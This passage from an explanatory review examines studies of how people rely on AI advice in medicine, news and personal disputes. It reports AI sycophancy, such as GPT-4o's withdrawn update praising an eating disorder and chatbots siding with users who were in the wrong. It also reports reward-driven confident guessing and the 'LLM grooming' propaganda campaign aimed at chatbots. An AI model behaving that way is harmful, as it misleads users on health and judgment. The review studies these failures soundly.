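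| Online, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% |

Rewards and feedback made people much better at the puzzles, but wrong advice still made them miss the same share of the questions they would otherwise have got right. They probably rejected more wrong advice mainly because they had solved more of the puzzles. The online baseline is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, and the design can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. Still, people given rewards and feedback did no better overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, averaging 63% with it and 64% without it.

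### Confidence without knowledge

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the laboratory, average confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and people who received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. In the online experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

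People who are unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

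In another of the experiments, people's confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when they had the AI, while their rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one did little to get people with AI to say "I don't know" again. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% without the reminder. People without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. It made little difference whether participants had asked for the advice or it appeared unprompted, as AI summaries now do above search results.

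Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer, but the data are also consistent with people applying the usual threshold to badly inflated confidence. With equal gains and losses, answering makes sense whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong, and people with the AI thought they very probably were right. They had no way of knowing that the questions came from a narrow area where this model nearly always failed. GPT-5.5 and two other newer models were often right on the same questions, apart from the hardest, so people who accepted answers just as readily from one of those models would have done better. But people apparently couldn't tell areas where the AI was reliable from areas where it was hopeless.

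People also overestimate how much time AI saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 Americans how long 24 small tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or finding the spelling mistakes in a sentence. Another 836 people then did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The forecasts for working alone were accurate on average. The forecasters expected AI to save over a minute per task, but the tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than forecast. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones.

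The chatbot replied within about three seconds, so a faster model would hardly help. Writing the request and reading the reply took up the time. AI did reduce effort, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and people may mistake an easier task for a quicker one. Someone who believes the chatbot has saved her a minute will see checking its answer as losing that minute.

### Radiologists and planted errors

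Radiologists have more reason to care about being right than online participants answering film questions and, unlike those participants, have training that might help them notice a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. Every suggestion was right in a practice round, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

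Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience therefore gave substantial protection, but even these specialists misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Because all these readings came with a suggestion, some of the gap reflects the benefit of right suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones.

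Dratsch and colleagues also wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and a real tool's mistakes might be different. For instance, they might cluster on images that radiologists also find hard. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which is high for a screening tool. Frequent errors should make radiologists more suspicious, so they might follow a wrong suggestion even more readily if errors were rare. But rare errors would do less harm in total, even if radiologists followed every one.

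A large trial of a real tool gives a better idea of AI's overall effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. Radiologists may well have made some mistakes by following the AI, but on these measures its benefits outweighed them.

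### Language models as advisers to doctors

Diagnosis from a patient's story is much more open-ended than finding a suspicious patch in an image, and AI's benefit there has been harder to obtain. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those who had GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those who had only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so the doctors who had it made almost no use of its advantage.

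In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a tool that listened to the conversation and kept an updated list of possible diagnoses on the screen, without the doctor having to ask. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The cases were deliberately hard. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the tool and 47.8% without it, but this difference was inconclusive.

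The twelve-point gain is not directly comparable with the two-point gain in the GPT-4 trial, because here the doctors without the tool were not allowed to look anything up. A good reference book might have produced some of the same gain. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the tool, although the adjudicators who marked the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

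Cusacovich and colleagues also measured how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice, which most studies of wrong advice leave out. The tool produced suggestions even when the doctor could not see them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in an estimated 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8% of those where they could not. The 17-point difference is the estimated effect of seeing the wrong suggestion. Counting every match as overreliance would have more than tripled that estimate. Even the 17-point difference is uncertain, since the study was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.09).

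Explanations should help doctors separate good suggestions from bad ones, because doctors can check the reasoning against what they know. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possibilities with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither of these gains was statistically significant.

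Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice hardly support their conclusion that explanations help doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the step-by-step argument and 30.6% with the single diagnosis, so the argument did not make them more likely to reject a mistake. With the list, they gave the model's top suggestion in 80.0% of such cases. These rates are based on only a handful of wrong cases in each format, and the cases were not always the same across formats.

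The benefit of step-by-step reasoning therefore probably came mainly from cases where the model was right. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. A sound argument may also have persuaded radiologists who would otherwise have ignored the advice. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the model's accuracy. It disappeared when they kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most. Explanations may well be useful, but a doctor can't rely on them to reveal a wrong diagnosis.

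### Making people think before they accept

If explanations don't prompt people to check an AI's advice, an interface can try to force them to, using what designers call *cognitive forcing functions*. The main ones make users give their own answer before they see the AI's, make them wait for the advice, or show it only on request. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. The forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Users disliked the most effective designs most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking. Shaw and Nave found that such people already resist wrong advice better than others, so the people who most need forcing functions seem to benefit least from them.

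Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has the clearest rationale, because they can then notice when the AI disagrees with them. But they have to do the whole task every time, so they lose most of the savings in effort that AI could offer. Answering first also doesn't fully prevent overreliance, since most laboratory studies of reliance already have people do this and still find overreliance. The problem may be worse when people ask the AI straight away.

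One of Shaw and Nave's experiments gives reason to doubt that people forced to wait will use the time to think. Some participants had 30 seconds per question, and others had as long as they liked. Among those who consulted the chatbot, people without a time limit followed its wrong answers 75% of the time, and people with one did so 72% of the time. More time did help people solve puzzles when they had no chatbot (47% against 33%), but evidently it did not make them suspicious of an answer they already had. A delay before the advice appears might work better, but it would still take a lot of time in routine work. For a radiologist who reads a hundred mammograms a day, a 30-second wait on each adds 50 minutes.

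Displaying the AI's confidence takes almost no time, and Shaw and Nave recommend it, though they did not test it. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), confidence scores helped people adjust how far they trusted an AI's individual predictions, but their decisions with the AI did not become more accurate. People need some knowledge the AI lacks to do better than it on cases where its confidence is low. The score also has to reflect the AI's actual uncertainty, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that language models tend not to express uncertainty. The ranked list in the radiology experiment was a rough way of showing doubt, and it did not stop radiologists from choosing the first item when it was wrong.

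Training is another possible remedy, but the evidence on it is mixed. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models after structured training in their use. But Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors with such training.

### When overriding the AI is the costlier mistake

Any of these remedies may also make people reject more correct advice, which does more harm the more accurate the AI is. In the trial with written cases, GPT-4 scored 92% and unaided doctors 74%. As a rough illustration, if those scores were rates of correct diagnosis and doctor and model erred independently, the model would be right and the doctor wrong in about 24 of 100 cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6. A doctor who always preferred her own opinion would therefore lose about four correct diagnoses for every one she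 saved.

A good doctor overrides advice selectively. Shaw and Nave's motivated participants did this quite well, rejecting 42% of the wrong answers they received and only 8% of the right ones. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, about five in six of their rejections were justified. But if they had rejected advice at the same rates from an AI that was right 92% of the time, about two in three of their rejections would have been mistakes, because right answers would have been much more common. They would have done better to accept everything. People would presumably override a better AI less often if they knew how good it was.

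Shaw and Nave accept this point. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right, though he worries about the gradual loss of skill. Experiments with planted errors show that people accept wrong answers they could have caught, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. The experiments can't show how often surrender is a mistake in ordinary life, because the experimenters choose the error rate.

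The argument for deferring to an AI is weaker when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. If an AI marks a scan as clear but the radiologist suspects a tumour, a second look may take an hour and cause some worry, while a missed cancer may kill the patient. She can reasonably investigate even when the AI is more likely to be right. For the same reason, she should take the AI's warning seriously if it flags a tumour she does not suspect. Following the more cautious opinion would protect patients from many errors by both doctors and AI, but it would also lead to more needless tests.

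A doctor who defers to a model also needs an accuracy figure that applies to their own patients. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who had sepsis and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its users had not noticed, because doctors can't judge a model's average accuracy from individual patients, even if they can recognise an absurd warning about one of them.

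## Asking chatbots about the news and about symptoms

Doctors can compare an AI's suggestion with what they learned in training. People who ask a chatbot why a government fell, or whether a stiff neck is dangerous, usually don't know the answer, so they have less to compare the chatbot's reply with. They could instead use a search engine, a newspaper or a health service's website. A chatbot's error rate matters mainly in comparison with the source people would otherwise have used, and many studies leave that comparison out.

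### Journalists grade the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

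The journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster and whether it gave enough context. The possible ratings were no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and minor slips counted as "some issues". The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). In late May, for example, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

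Gemini caused most of the sourcing problems. The journalists found a significant one in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been 18%. Yet Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors excluding misquotations, with 14% of its answers affected compared with 16% to 20% for the others. An answer with bad sources may therefore still be true, but the bad sources do harm because readers can't use the links to check it.

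The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act, so they had an interest in finding mistakes. Hiding the assistants' names did not remove that interest, but project teams also checked that there was clear evidence for each significant problem. The prompts are a more serious problem, because every one asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have encouraged assistants to cite that material where it fit poorly. But the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI assistants away from their articles, which should have improved the answers.

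The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and the share of answers to its questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Inaccuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with a few hundred answers in each round. The comparison is also rough. The earlier round used paid versions of three of the assistants, which should make the later results look worse, but the later questions included fewer breaking stories, which should make them look better. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. This is needed because the study's ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and its Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both several generations old by late 2026. The 45% figure describes the products of mid-2025 and is a poor guide to the error rate of current ones.

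The journalists did not grade search results or news articles by the same standard, so the study can't show that assistants are worse than the alternatives. It is more useful for comparing questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Assistants often mixed reports from different dates. A chatbot is probably good enough for a settled fact, but for a story that is still changing, a reader would do better to open the latest report, which is usually just as easy to find.

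### Why a guess sounds like an answer

It is hard for readers to allow for these errors because a language model writes a guess in the same fluent prose as a well-established fact, and it rarely declines to answer. In the EBU study, the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, a count that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web.

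One explanation, which the EBU takes from OpenAI researchers, is that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lower the model's score on average.

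Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test that does penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience consists of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and it measures what a model can recall. The firm also calculates what it calls the *hallucination rate*:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

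The hallucination rate leaves out questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to three and responds "I don't know" to the other two. Its hallucination rate is 60%, although it was wrong on only 3% of the questions. The rate measures approximately how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It is approximate because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

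Current models differ widely on this measure. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later the same day one of 2%, but those figures are not comparable with the 59%.

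What the rates mean for a user also depends on how often each model is right. Artificial Analysis's overall index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and it lists scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combining these scores with the hallucination rates gives the following estimates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
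|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini. A programmer who can test the suggested code may prefer Claude. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine should prefer Gemini, because when it declines to answer, they can ask a pharmacist. In the film-detail experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", so a model that never gives that answer may make its users less likely to give it too.

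These questions are much harder than most of what people ask, so error rates on everyday questions should be far lower. The best models have also improved quickly since the test appeared in November 2025, when they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

### Propaganda meant for chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web has less need to guess, but its answers then depend on what is online. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper of that name, consists of about 150 websites. They mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in dozens of languages in 2024, according to a text in the AI Incident Database.

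The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the network was writing for machines, a tactic its researchers called "LLM grooming". Their *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says the aim may be to get chatbots to reproduce Russian propaganda. The network's articles could do this by entering training data or by turning up when a chatbot searches the web.

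In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that the tactic seemed to work. It had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their answers and gave no real response in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. They rejected the claims in the remaining answers, about 48%. NewsGuard did not publish the results for individual chatbots.

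Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, so some answers must have referred to such a site without repeating the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics that reliable outlets have hardly covered, so a search finds little except propaganda. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), supports this in one respect, since no chatbot referred to a Pravda site when asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, a false claim from NewsGuard's test.

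The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard selected claims because the network had spread them, so its 33% is the failure rate on questions where failure was most likely. The chatbots also had time to improve between the two tests, and NewsGuard's own publicity may have prompted companies to correct those answers. But 13 questions are too few to show that the problem is small in general. Neither study measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda in a chatbot's answer. This must happen much less often than in either test, because few people ask about these claims.

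The disagreement about the cause matters more. If propaganda had changed what models learn in training, it could distort answers on any topic, and users couldn't tell which. If the cause is data voids, the danger is confined to obscure claims, and a chatbot could avoid it by saying that it found no reliable source. The evidence for data voids seems stronger, but a propagandist can still fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes how a false story can also end up in chatbot answers by spreading through enough fringe websites, even if nobody was targeting chatbots.

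A search engine would presumably find the same propaganda in a data void, but its user at least sees a list of unfamiliar websites and may notice that no known newspaper has reported the story. A chatbot turns the same pages into a paragraph that reads like any other, so its user has to open the sources to notice this.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

Unlike the news studies, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared people using chatbots with people using their usual sources. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action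 for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, assigned at random, or were in a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

The models did well at naming conditions when Bean and colleagues gave them the full scenarios directly, but people who used them did not.

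| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | a little under half (estimated from the odds ratio) | about the same as people with a model |

The control group was clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. The choice of action matters more for a patient's safety, and the groups did not differ measurably on that. Both tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The trial therefore shows that chatbots were no improvement on a web search for people's decisions, but not that they made those decisions worse. Even if people had copied the models' choices exactly, they would have been right only 56% of the time.

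The models lost part of their advantage before they gave any advice. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. One user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these 16 conversations, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

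A chatbot's advice can depend heavily on a detail that the user leaves out. In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were very similar, but only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked the first user about that. Even without that detail, the symptoms were alarming enough that GPT-4o should not have told the first user to lie down.

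An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. It did so in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants named one in their final answer. The advice was mixed. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident", and few people without medical training could have chosen much better.

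The scoring also exaggerates this loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a participant who copied out everything the model mentioned would have scored about twice as high without understanding any more. But the control group was scored by the same rule and still did better.

Tests without human participants would have missed these problems. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. How often they did so in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people had. The simulated patients in the Spanish trial of a diagnostic tool for family doctors may likewise have been easier to interview than real patients.

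### Newer chatbots that ask questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cites internal data and says that newer models answer health questions significantly better. Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in the same article that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. For instance, they can check where it hurts when the chatbot asks, but they may also be frightened.

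One of the trial's co-authors replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent failures to judge urgency in such studies come from how researchers pose the questions. Models with better medical knowledge would probably not have helped Bean's participants much, because the models could already identify the relevant conditions. The participants needed a chatbot that asked for the missing facts and made clear which of its suggestions mattered.

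Google researchers tested the first of these in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who had real symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy was about 28% higher in the versions that interviewed. Whether the chatbot asked the standard questions that doctors learn (77.5% correct) or chose its own (72.1%) made no clear difference.

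All five versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already an old model, so the improvement came from the design of the conversation. In 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. That comparison is unfair to the doctors, who could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Breda and colleagues could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may have different illnesses from those who don't.

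The study scored the chatbot's list but not what people did after reading it, and no group used a search engine. Bean's participants struggled to pick the right condition from two or three suggestions, so a list of five might confuse people more. A smaller Google study came closer to real care, in which a chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The Google study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

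Chatbots may already be better than search engines for self-contained health questions. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) compared four search engines with seven language models on 150 questions. The search engines answered 50% to 70% correctly and the models about 80%. Nobody in this study had to describe a symptom or choose between diagnoses, which is where Bean's participants went wrong.

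Whether a chatbot is better than a search engine for checking symptoms depends a lot on which websites the search finds. Comments from participants in Bean's control group suggest that search engines often took them to the NHS website, which lists warning signs that a patient might not think to mention to a chatbot. In a country without a comparable public website, people might find worse advice by searching, and a chatbot might then be an improvement.

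## Chatbots that agree with the user

If someone asks a chatbot about a stiff neck, a doctor may later tell them whether the answer was right. But there is no such test when someone asks whether she treated her sister unfairly, so she may never notice that the chatbot took her side. Such questions are common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists advice and support among the main uses of AI, and cites a finding that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice.

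### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained about flattery. One user pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations that celebrated this. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

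OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score the chatbot is trained to raise. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

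None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because both the trial and the new training signal depended heavily on whether people liked the replies, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

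OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also said that it had not focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its explanation of the failure is plausible, but it came just a week after the launch. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to see whether the flattery went away.

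### How approval turns into agreement

OpenAI trains a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good replies written by people or other models. Next, it writes its own replies to many prompts, and each reply receives a score, called a *reward*. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

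Made-up numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If users' ratings have weight *u* in the total and the main signal has the rest, the rewards are:

candid reply = 0.8(1 − *u*) + 0.5*u* = 0.8 − 0.3*u*

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − *u*) + 0.8*u* = 0.6 + 0.2*u*

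Flattery scores higher than candour in training when *u* exceeds 0.4. Suppose *u* starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.15. Either change alone raises *u* to only 0.35, so training still favours candour, but both together raise it to 0.5, and training then favours flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, which fits OpenAI's account of its update.

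A model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. People rate a reply when they read it, long before they see whether the advice harms their business or their family relationships. The ratings therefore measure how good the advice felt, and a model trained on them learns to give advice that feels good.

### What an echo is worth as evidence

A chatbot's agreement can mislead someone even if every sentence it writes is true. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she was in the right in a quarrel with her sister, and she asks for a second opinion. How much more confident she should become if the adviser agrees depends on how often that adviser would have agreed anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts it in terms of odds:

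new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right) / (chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Her odds of being right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If a candid friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, the friend's agreement multiplies those odds by 8/3. The new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

| Adviser | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Her justified confidence after agreement |
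|---|---|---|---|
| Candid friend | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Partly sycophantic chatbot | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| Wholly sycophantic chatbot | 95% | 95% | 60% |

The wholly sycophantic chatbot gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 60%. But if she mistakes its agreement for a candid opinion, she will move to 80%. If she then makes the same mistake with another chatbot of the same kind, she will reach 91%, although both chatbots only repeated her own view.

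She is also less likely to hear that she is wrong. Of 100 people in her position, 40 are in the wrong. The candid friend would tell 28 of them so, while the wholly sycophantic chatbot would tell two. The chatbot need not lie to the other 38, because it can truthfully point out that the sister arrived late and did not apologise, and leave out anything that might excuse the sister.

A user who has quarreled with her sister can keep a chatbot from echoing her view by describing the quarrel as one between two strangers, without saying which one she is, and asking who was at fault. This helps only partly, because the chatbot still has only her account, and her sister might give a different one.

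### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how often chatbots take the user's side by giving 11,587 questions and statements to eleven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

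The human figure to compare with the 51% is zero only because of how Cheng and colleagues chose the cases, and individual readers must have disagreed about some of them. A model's agreement can still be some evidence that a user is right, even if the model sides with half of the people who are wrong, as long as it sides with a larger share of those who are right. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. That percentage excludes replies that took no clear position, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

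Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either an approving or a critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of approval compared with criticism, on seven-point scales.

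| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

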